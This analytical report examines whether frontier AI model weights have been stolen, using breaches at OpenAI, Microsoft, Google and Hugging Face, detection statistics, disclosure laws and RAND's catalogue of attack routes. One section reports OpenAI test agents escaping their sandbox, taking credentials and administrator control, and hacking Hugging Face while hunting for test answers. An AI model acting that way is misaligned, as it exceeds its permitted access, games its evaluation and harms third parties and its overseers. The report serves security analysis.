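Outsiders and employees have taken secrets from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, where many developers store their models. None of the companies has reported losing model weights in these incidents. How reassuring that is depends on how well each company could tell what the intruders had copied and whether they got close to the weights.

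### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024, citing two unnamed people familiar with the incident. The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

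OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff about the hack at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. They also informed the board, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had not stolen customer or partner information. They did not tell the FBI either. They thought the hacker was acting privately and knew of no link to another country's government, so they did not see the incident as a national security threat. The public learned of it about fifteen months after staff did. It is not known how long the hacker had access before OpenAI noticed.

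OpenAI has since acknowledged the break-in. A spokesperson told the technology site TechRepublic that the company had found and fixed the underlying problem, according to Vumetric's repost of the article, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024). However, most of the detail about what the hacker took still comes from unnamed sources.

The Times article does not mention weights, but the two sources said that the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI "houses and builds its AI". If every copy of the weights was in those systems, the hacker did not reach any. Some copies may have been elsewhere, since Thiergart said that researchers sometimes kept weights on their laptops, but nothing suggests that this hacker got into a laptop.

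ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* adds that the hacker is not believed to have exposed any training data, algorithms, results or customer data. This seems inconsistent with the theft of design details, unless "algorithms" means the code itself rather than employees' descriptions of it.

Some OpenAI employees thought the company was taking the matter too lightly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, wrote a memo to the board saying that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said the company cited a leak of other information but that the real reason was political. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure and disputed many of his later claims. He had a grievance by the time he spoke publicly, but he wrote the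 memo while he still worked there.

### Microsoft's corporate email, 2023 to 2024

The Safety Report mentions the summer 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service, which US officials attributed to hackers linked to China. A later intrusion by Russia's foreign intelligence service is more relevant to AI because Microsoft's announcement of it specifically mentioned AI systems.

A Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard got into the company's corporate email in late November 2023. Microsoft detected the break-in about seven weeks later, on 12 January 2024, and announced it a week after that. The intruders reached the accounts of a small percentage of employees, including senior leaders and members of the security and legal teams, and took some emails and attached documents. Microsoft thought they were at first trying to find out what the company knew about them.

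In the January announcement, Microsoft said it had no evidence that the group had reached customers' systems, production systems, source code or AI systems. Microsoft was already running OpenAI's models for its cloud customers, so "AI systems" presumably included machines holding the weights of some of the world's most capable models. If so, Microsoft was in effect saying it had no sign that the group had accessed those machines.

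But Microsoft had been investigating for only a week when it made its January statement about source code. In March 2024 it reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems. The January statement was out of date within two months, and Fireworks's first bulletin was out of date within one month. The March update did not address AI systems separately.

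The group appears to have been looking for correspondence and the passwords and keys it contained. So even if it took no weights, that is weak evidence that Microsoft could have protected them from a state that was trying to steal them.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centre designs, 2022 to 2026

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files for about a year while pursuing business ventures in China. A jury has examined the evidence against him, so what he took is better established than what the hackers took from OpenAI or Microsoft.

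Google hired Ding in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where it trains and runs large models. According to the original indictment, as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded files to a personal account on Google's cloud service from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. Counts of what he took vary because prosecutors' figures changed, as Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* sets out. Prosecutors first cited more than 500 files, then more than 1,000, and at the trial they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

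The jury found that Ding had stolen trade secrets about the hardware and software of Google's AI supercomputers. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists details of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The list does not include model weights, so someone with these documents would have learned a good deal about building an AI data centre but would still have had to train a model.

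Ding seems to have had that in mind. In 2022, Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that he told Google about neither company. They also said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google ID card so that Ding would appear to be at the office.

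According to the indictment, Ding began uploading files in May 2022, and Google discovered those uploads about nineteen months later. In early December 2023, it noticed some further uploads. Ding told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Less than two weeks before he resigned that month, he downloaded the earlier material from his cloud account to his own computer. At the end of December, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investors' conference in Beijing. It then searched his network activity history and found the uploads from May 2022 onward. The public learned of the case when prosecutors announced the charges in March 2024.

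According to the indictment, Ding avoided notice by pasting material from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. This method works for text and diagrams, but not for a model's billions of weights. Uploading weights might also have set off alarms that his much smaller documents did not. The case therefore shows that Google failed for more than a year to notice an insider taking documents, but not whether it would have noticed one taking a model.

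In January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known he would benefit the Chinese government when he copied the files. The timing probably mattered, because Ding did not apply for a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai until late 2023, months after the uploads at issue. In that application, he promised to help China catch up in computing power.

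The trade secret convictions stood, and each count carried a maximum sentence of ten years. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

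Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can work through a long task on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, which Hugging Face seemed likely to hold.

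Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells, was also involved.

#### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI gave its fullest account of the break-in. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, and took full control of at least one machine. They also gained administrator rights over several clusters (groups of machines managed together). Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, private networks, code repositories and staff messaging.

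The agents downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data. They altered another private repository, but the change never reached the live service. They also used four accounts on four outside services, two of them as staging posts. One involved software that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face later corrected its account of the incident to say that Modal's own systems were not compromised.

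Hugging Face stores private models for its customers, so the agents could in principle have come across unpublished weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It reported no evidence of tampering with public models, but this did not rule out the copying of private ones, and the company was then still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data.

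In a longer, more specific account on 27 July, Hugging Face said that "the only customer content accessed was five datasets", whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). It added that no other "customer-facing" models or datasets were affected. "Customer-facing" could mean only the public ones, but a customer's private model is surely customer content, so by Hugging Face's account the agents reached no private weights.

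This denial is better supported than the first bulletin from Fireworks. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, and OpenAI investigated the same events separately and contributed to Hugging Face's account. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, network records also ruled out bulk copying from an internal database that the agents had read. The same summary reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that a fuller analysis recovered, which shows how easily a quick check can mislead.

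If no private model was exposed, that may be because the agents were trying to solve a security test and had no evident reason to look for models. The private files they downloaded included a 731-megabyte file from a user's account, which is larger than many of the LoRA files that adapt a public model to a customer's needs. An intruder looking for such files with administrator rights over several clusters might well have been able to find and take some.

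#### What they reached inside OpenAI

The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, in what OpenAI describes as a separate incident from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. On 19 July, agents took full control of a machine in the research environment and then gained administrator rights over a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. They obtained access tokens for the services that store the company's secrets and manage access rights. They also opened connections that may have exposed a small part of the company's internal systems to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets.

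OpenAI said that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. That assurance does not cover a research model's weights, which are neither. OpenAI's account of the activity on its own systems does not list weights among the things the agents reached. This is some evidence that they did not reach any, but it is weaker than an explicit denial.

According to the account of the clean-up, OpenAI had shut down work with the family of research models involved and "locked down" their weights by 23 July. It found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family on 29 July. It also moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them. One would expect these steps from a company that wanted to stop anyone from running the models again, so they do not imply that a copy had left the company. But OpenAI needed almost a week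 to find the additional checkpoint, even with the whole company mobilised, which supports RAND's concern about the number of places where weights are kept.

#### Detection and disclosure

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their network access on Monday 13 July. It announced the break-in three days later without knowing who was responsible. According to noze, several of the company's security tools picked up signs of the attack, but the system did not rate the alerts as serious enough or connect them while the attack was under way.

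OpenAI had earlier warnings. By about 26 May, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity that responders traced to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day.

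On 17 July, after reading about the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. It did not yet know that its agents were responsible. On 19 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI led its investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and the two companies compared findings the next day. OpenAI had taken twelve days to discover what its agents were doing on the internet, and it announced its role a day later, on 21 July. The company later conceded that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

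These agents started inside OpenAI's network, while an outside hacker trying to steal weights would first have to break in. But a spy on the staff, or a state that had already compromised one machine, would start from a similar position and would probably take more care not to be noticed. The agents were so active that they crashed the internal software service on 4 July, which led responders to the first compromise. OpenAI might have needed longer to find a quieter intruder.

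Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta lost control of models during tests. According to Axios, both companies said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems before release.

### Reports of access and theft at frontier developers up to December 2026

Reports in 2026 also described unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. Even if the reports are accurate, they describe people using the model without copying its weights.

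A news search for stolen model weights, covering the period up to December 2026, found no alleged or confirmed theft from a frontier developer. The closest match was the Fireworks breach reported by Greig. The search was a single query with ten results, so it could easily have missed a case that received little coverage or that reporters described in other words. It did not look specifically for criminal charges against insiders over weights.

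When the jury convicted Ding in January 2026, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. If that is right, no US court had by then convicted anyone of economic espionage for stealing a model's weights. But the official's statement does not cover ordinary trade secret theft, the more likely charge for an employee who took weights to sell to a rival company or to start one.

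## What the lack of public cases does and does not show

No confirmed theft of weights from a frontier developer is publicly known. Such thefts may be rare, or they may happen and stay hidden. They could stay hidden because copying leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice, and a victim who does notice may have no duty to tell the public. A spy also has reason to keep the theft secret. One argument that thefts are rare is that rivals have cheaper ways to get a similar model, and a stolen one is of limited use without a large supply of chips.

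### Who would keep a theft secret

Copying a file does not change it, so a developer whose weights were stolen could go on selling the model as before, and its customers would notice nothing. Unless the thief published the files, the only signs would be indirect, such as a record of someone opening them or an unusual flow of data out of the network. NovelAI, Meta and Mistral had clearer evidence because outsiders had posted their files online.

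Whether a thief keeps quiet depends on what the thief wants. A government that steals a model for its own use has good reasons for secrecy. Banerjee mentions the diplomatic consequences of being known to have stolen a leading American model. He also expects developers to tighten security after a theft, so an exposed thief might not get a second chance. He adds, however, that there could be many chances because security is hard.

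Other thieves would give themselves away. An activist who believed that all models should be open would publish the weights. A criminal who wanted a ransom would have to contact the victim. In the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, victims learned of the break-in from the attacker in 44% of ransomware cases, compared with 14% of all cases, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). A victim who paid might still keep the theft quiet, but a criminal whose demand failed could publish the files.

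Sellers fall somewhere in between. Banerjee thinks other governments might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, though he doubts it would be worth the price. Buyers would have their own reasons for secrecy, but each sale would increase the number of people who knew about the theft.

The lack of public cases is therefore fairly good evidence that no activist has obtained a leading closed model. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence services, which have the most to gain from keeping a theft secret and are also the attackers most able to carry one out.

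### How long intruders go unnoticed

Security companies measure "dwell time", the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone detects the break-in. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median was 14 days. It was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The longest intrusions, which lasted 393 days on average, involved BRICKSTORM, a hidden way into a network that attackers install on equipment such as routers.

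These figures bear on RAND's point that a large model is hard to smuggle out. To take the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model within 14 days, an intruder would need to send about 13 megabits per second continuously. Over 122 days, the rate falls to 1.5 megabits per second, less than a high-definition video stream uses. A real thief would have to send data faster than this, because they would first have to find the weights and could not know how much time was left. Even so, an intruder who can stay for months can send the data much less conspicuously than one who has to finish in two weeks.

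Mandiant's figures probably understate the problem, because they include only intrusions that someone eventually found. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, an outside party told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the remaining 14%. A spy who took only weights would not contact the victim, and outsiders would have little chance of seeing stolen files that never left a government's own machines.

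Finding an intruder does not always reveal what the intruder took. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, but the median espionage intrusion lasted 122 days. In at least half of these intrusions, such logs would no longer cover the first weeks by the time of discovery. Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting arm, explains in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that the routers and similar devices spies prefer have little storage and cannot run the usual security software, so investigators find few traces. Some attackers also delete logs and disguise when they changed files.

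Mandiant warns that a company without firm evidence may have to assume the worst and disclose a larger breach than occurred. If AI developers did this, poor logs would lead to false alarms about stolen weights as well as missed thefts. But companies disclose the worst case mainly when they have a duty to disclose, as they often do when personal data is involved. Whether developers have such a duty for weights depends on the reporting rules.

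The averages also may not apply to frontier developers. Mandiant's cases come from more than 16 industries, and most of its clients have no single set of files as valuable as a leading model. A developer can monitor the servers that hold its weights especially closely, so it may notice someone copying a model much sooner than it would notice someone reading email. Mandiant also sells investigations and security services, so it has an interest in drawing attention to slow detection, though that is no reason to think its figures are wrong.

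The public may not learn of a break-in until long after the company detects it. OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion into its internal forum, but the public learned of it more than a year later, and only through a newspaper. A similar delay could easily hide a recent theft of weights. Detection also takes time. If spies had copied a model in October 2025 and stayed undetected for the median 122 days, the developer would have found them in February 2026, after the Safety Report's cut-off. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence about 2023 than about the past year.

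### What the law requires developers to report

Several laws now require AI developers or large companies to report serious incidents. Most would not make a quiet theft of weights public, because they apply only after someone has been hurt or because reports go confidentially to a government office.

Of these rules, only the one in US securities law leads directly to a public announcement. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, began requiring them to disclose important cyberattacks on a form called 8-K. The two state laws focus on AI. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold and much of the same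 wording. In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show they comply.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it, and how soon | Would the public learn of a theft with no visible harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule | A cyberattack that is "material", meaning important to investors | The public, within four business days after the company decides that the attack is material | Yes, if the company is covered and considers the theft material |
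| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, that leads to death or injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health, property or critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay | No |
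| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including a serious cybersecurity breach in which weights leave the developer's control | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, with a first report within five days for such a breach | No, unless the developer or an authority chose to announce it |

#### The securities rule

The securities rule would expose some thefts, but a company has to disclose only the attacks it judges to be material. A developer whose main asset is one model would find it hard to call the theft of that model immaterial, while a conglomerate with many other sources of income could more easily do so. The rule also lets the US attorney general delay a disclosure that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and a foreign state's theft of a frontier model could well qualify.

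A larger gap is that the rule does not cover most privately held companies, and OpenAI was privately held when the hacker got into its forum. Microsoft, which is publicly traded, filed a form 8-K in January 2024 to report the Russian intrusion into its email. If a listed cloud company lost a private developer's weights, it might have to report the attack, but it would base that decision on what mattered to its own investors.

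#### California and New York

Both state laws define a "critical safety incident" to include theft of a frontier model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovered a theft the same day would have nothing to report under this heading until someone was hurt. It would then have to learn of the injury and connect it to the stolen copy. That would be difficult if the thief ran the model on private machines, because the developer would have no record of its use.

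The other three kinds of critical safety incident do not close this gap. Two require actual harm. The third covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This might apply to an AI that copied out its own weights, which Banerjee includes in his list of attackers, but would not apply to a human thief. A fall in the value of the developer's shares does not count as harm to property under New York's law either.

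New York nearly had a broader rule. An earlier text of the act on the New York State Senate's website counted the theft of weights as a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody was injured. *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, describes the same definition in the bill that the legislature passed. According to the National Law Review, the act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 still contained this definition and required reports to the state's homeland security division within 72 hours.

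Hochul had objected that the bill was not specific enough and had agreed changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They brought the law into line with California's, as the law firm DWT explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), though New York kept its shorter deadline. The state also adopted the condition about death or injury. DWT warns that the federal government may challenge both states' laws, since President Trump has ordered agencies to oppose state AI rules that they consider too burdensome.

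Even when a developer reports an incident, the public may learn only that it occurred, and not which company or model it involved. California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws. Each state will instead produce a yearly summary, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, that combines the incidents and removes the names. The summaries must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

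Other parts of the laws could help indirectly. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights. The laws also bar developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. A company that knew of a theft and publicly described its weights as secure might break that rule, but one that said nothing would not have made a statement. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

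DWT notes that the New York law's definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that only host other people's models. So the law would not have required Fireworks to report the October breach for the models it only hosted, even if the law had been in force and someone had been hurt.

#### The European Union

The EU's code of practice is the only one of the five rules that specifically covers the theft of weights even if it causes no injury. It lists the loss of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. But signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The AI Act applies whether or not a company signs, but it defines serious incidents by the harm they cause.

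A report under the code would go to the AI Office, which must keep business secrets confidential. A theft could therefore be reported this way without contradicting the Safety Report, which covers only publicly documented cases.

### What silence does to the odds

A simple calculation shows how much the lack of public cases should change someone's mind. Suppose that, before looking at the public record, a person thought there was a 30% chance that someone had stolen a frontier developer's weights. Suppose also that a theft would have had a 20% chance of becoming public by now. Both figures are only examples.

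Out of 1,000 imaginary histories, 300 then contain a theft. The public learns of it in 60 of them, and it stays hidden in the other 240. Since no theft is publicly known, the real history must be one of those 240 or one of the 700 without a theft. The chance of a hidden theft is therefore 240 out of 940, or about 26%, so the lack of public cases lowers the estimate only slightly from the initial 30%.

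If a theft had an 80% chance of becoming public, only 60 of the 300 thefts would remain hidden. The chance that a theft had happened, given no public case, would be 60 out of 760, or about 8%. In general, if p is the starting estimate and d is the chance that a theft becomes public, the estimate after no case has become public is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

| Starting estimate | If 20% of thefts become public | If 50% do | If 80% do |
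|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 8% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 23% |

Two people who agree on the starting estimate can therefore reach very different final estimates if they assume different values of d, which nobody has measured. Measuring it would require a count of thefts that includes the hidden ones. Mandiant's figures do not provide that count, because they measure how long detected intrusions lasted, not how many escaped detection. The yearly summaries from California and New York will not provide it either, because they leave out thefts that hurt nobody.

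A single value of d also hides the difference between kinds of thief. Suppose the 30% consists of 15% for a thief who would publish the weights and 15% for a spy, with at most one theft. A publisher's theft might have a 95% chance of becoming known and a spy's only 10%. If no theft has become known, the chance that one happened falls to about 17%. Almost all of that is the chance of theft by a spy, which rises slightly, from 15% to 16%, because nearly ruling out the publisher makes each remaining possibility a little more likely. Someone who worries mainly about states therefore learns almost nothing from the lack of public cases.

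The lack of public cases is better evidence against frequent theft than against a single theft. If each theft had a 20% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, a single theft would stay hidden 80% of the time. Five would all stay hidden about 33% of the time, and ten about 11%. But the thefts might not be independent. If one intelligence service used the same method against several developers, its thefts could all stay hidden or all be exposed together.

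### Why theft may really be rare

A rival can gain a frontier model's abilities without taking its weights by distilling it, which means training another model on its answers. The rival can collect these answers through ordinary customer accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

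Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used resellers, which spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

The campaigns focused on skills such as programming, using software tools and working through long tasks. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, producing worked examples from which another model could learn to reason. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so the grades could guide another model's training.

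Anthropic says it identified the companies "with high confidence" from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched some of Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It noticed MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

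These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and it did not publish the underlying records. It also used the episode to argue for US limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. But according to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a committee of the US House of Representatives, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's allegation as one of breaking "corporate law", but Anthropic's post refers to breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Neither company alleged that weights were stolen.

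If Anthropic is right, the campaigns are mild evidence that the three companies did not have Claude's weights. A company with a stolen copy could have produced as many answers as its chips allowed, without paying resellers or losing accounts. The Chinese state could still have stolen a model and not shared it with private companies, or a company could have stolen an older model and still wanted answers from the newest one.

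The campaigns also show that companies want these models badly enough to break the rules. If theft is rare, a better explanation than a lack of motive is that distillation gave these companies much of what they wanted at less cost and risk than a break-in.

#### Open models and scarce chips

Anyone can also download an open-weight model for free. Banerjee argues that if such models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, a thief gains little from stolen weights, because comparable ones will soon be legally available. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the gap and on which models one compares. Developers use some models internally before release and never release others, so the gap between the best open model and the best secret one may be wider than comparisons of public models suggest.

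Banerjee doubts that a thief, even a state such as Russia, could profit from selling public access, partly because chips are scarce. But a government that wanted the model for its own hackers, analysts or weapons researchers would need only enough chips for those users, and it would not have to make a profit.

Chip shortages also do not clearly favour distillation over theft. Anthropic says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. A distiller has to collect the original model's answers and then train a new model on them, whereas a thief can run the stolen model straight away. That would be a reason for someone with few chips to prefer theft.

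### How the two explanations compare

The argument that theft is rare is strongest for commercial rivals and ordinary criminals. Rivals can distil a model or build on an open one instead of stealing weights. The group that Fireworks blamed for its first breach makes its money from stolen access, so it does not need the weights. Thefts by rivals and criminals would also be the most likely to come to light, through a competing product, a ransom demand or a public sale. Their limited motive and the lack of public cases both suggest that they have carried out few thefts from frontier developers.

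Neither consideration applies much to intelligence services. Distillation works only on models that a developer lets outsiders use, and open-weight models are no substitute for a secret system that is well ahead of them. A state might reasonably spend a great deal on stealing such a system and keep the theft secret for years. It might instead decide that the diplomatic risk was too great or that stealing research methods would be more useful.

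Companies' openness about distillation does not show that they would be as open about a theft. Anthropic could present distillation campaigns as an industry-wide problem and as support for a policy it favoured, whereas a company announcing the theft of its weights would be admitting that its own defences had failed. Even Fireworks, which was more forthcoming than many companies might be, did not acknowledge the affected weights until a month after its first bulletin.

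The public record therefore justifies some confidence that nobody is routinely stealing frontier models for profit or publication, but not much confidence that no state has quietly copied one. An estimate of that risk has to rest mainly on whether a state could get in, given its abilities and the defences it would face.

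## RAND's 2024 study and the record of top-tier attackers

Whether a state could steal a frontier model depends on what its best hackers and spies can do, and most of the evidence about that is secret. To work around this, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues interviewed experts and collected past attacks on other kinds of target for their RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The study introduced the attacker classes OC1 to OC5 and the security levels SL1 to SL5. It consists largely of informed estimates, which can be partly checked against the few state operations that have become public.

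### How RAND made the study

Five of the six authors were at RAND. The sixth, Dan Lahav, was at the security company Pattern Labs and is chief executive of Irregular, according to Irregular's page about the study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND paid for the work with gifts from its supporters (RAND, 2024).

The authors interviewed 32 experts (31 according to their conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government specialists in information security for national security, and six came from the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked with frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats. More than half had therefore worked in or with frontier AI companies, which helps with facts about those companies but not with what foreign intelligence services can do.

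RAND also drew on academic papers, security companies' reports, official documents and the press to compile a list of "attack vectors", meaning ways for an attacker to get closer to a model's weights. It included a vector if it found a real case in which someone had used it successfully against a digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that real cases existed but were not public. Outsiders can check the published cases but have to trust the experts on the rest.

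To estimate which attackers could use each vector, the authors first asked the experts for scores. They then shared draft scores with the experts, invited corrections and held workshops where the experts could debate one another. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The authors describe the result as a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than a calculated average.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

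The final list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Some are what most people would call hacking, but others involve burglary, bribery or military force.

The category "running unauthorized code" covers making a machine carry out the attacker's commands, usually by exploiting a flaw in its software. Even an old flaw can be enough, as in a breach at the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer that had had a fix available for more than two years. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists. A single one sells for $10,000 to $2.5 million. RAND treats access to a large stock of zero-days as a separate vector, because defences that would stop an attacker with two may not stop one with fifty. It expects the Chinese government to have such a stock, since Chinese law requires people who discover flaws to tell the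 state before the software's maker.

An attacker can also obtain someone's credentials, such as passwords and keys. Lapsus$, a loose group with some teenage members, used deceptive messages and hijacked phone numbers to get into Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and other companies. A more ambitious approach is to undermine the system that checks credentials or encrypts data. For decades, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption it sold to other governments.

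Sometimes an attacker can bypass the main defences by finding a less secure copy. A thief who stole a laptop from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs got records on 17.5 million people. The equivalent at an AI company would be a forgotten checkpoint on a researcher's machine.

Five vectors are specific to AI. They include flaws in the software that trains and runs models. Flaws in Ray, a program that many leading AI companies use, let attackers compromise models and steal computing power. Distillation is also on the list, although it copies no weights. In model extraction, the attacker tries to calculate the weights from a large number of the model's answers. Researchers with ordinary customer access have recovered one part of several OpenAI models this way. Some of RAND's experts thought extracting a whole model would be very easy, while others thought it was obviously infeasible.

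The category of unusual access to data includes breaking into an "air-gapped" network, which has no connection to the outside world. The security company ESET counted 17 sets of malicious software that had used USB devices to reach such networks over 15 years, and it suspected that states were behind all of them. The category also includes side channels, which are unintended leaks of information through hardware's timing, power use or radio emissions. Many experts thought side channels were too slow to leak a whole model, but an attacker could use one to obtain the key that decrypts the model.

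Physical attacks range from leaving an infected USB stick in a car park to seizing a building. Thieves posing as night cleaners installed devices that recorded keystrokes at a London office of the Sumitomo Mitsui bank. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, armed soldiers broke into data centres across the country.

In a supply chain attack, the intruder gets in through one of the victim's suppliers. Hackers who wanted payment data from the American retailer Target first broke into the company that maintained its heating and air conditioning.

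The last category is human intelligence, which means getting people to help. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade because she opposed American policy in Central America. RAND points out that a recruiter doesn't have to admit to working for a foreign state. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might agree to help someone who claimed to be trying to slow it down.

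Strong protection in one category does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a company that fixed every software flaw could still lose a model to a bribed engineer.

### What each class of attacker has and can do

RAND defines its five classes by the resources behind an operation, so one organisation can belong to different classes in different operations. An intelligence service might assign ten people to a minor target and a thousand to a major one.

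| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and servers |
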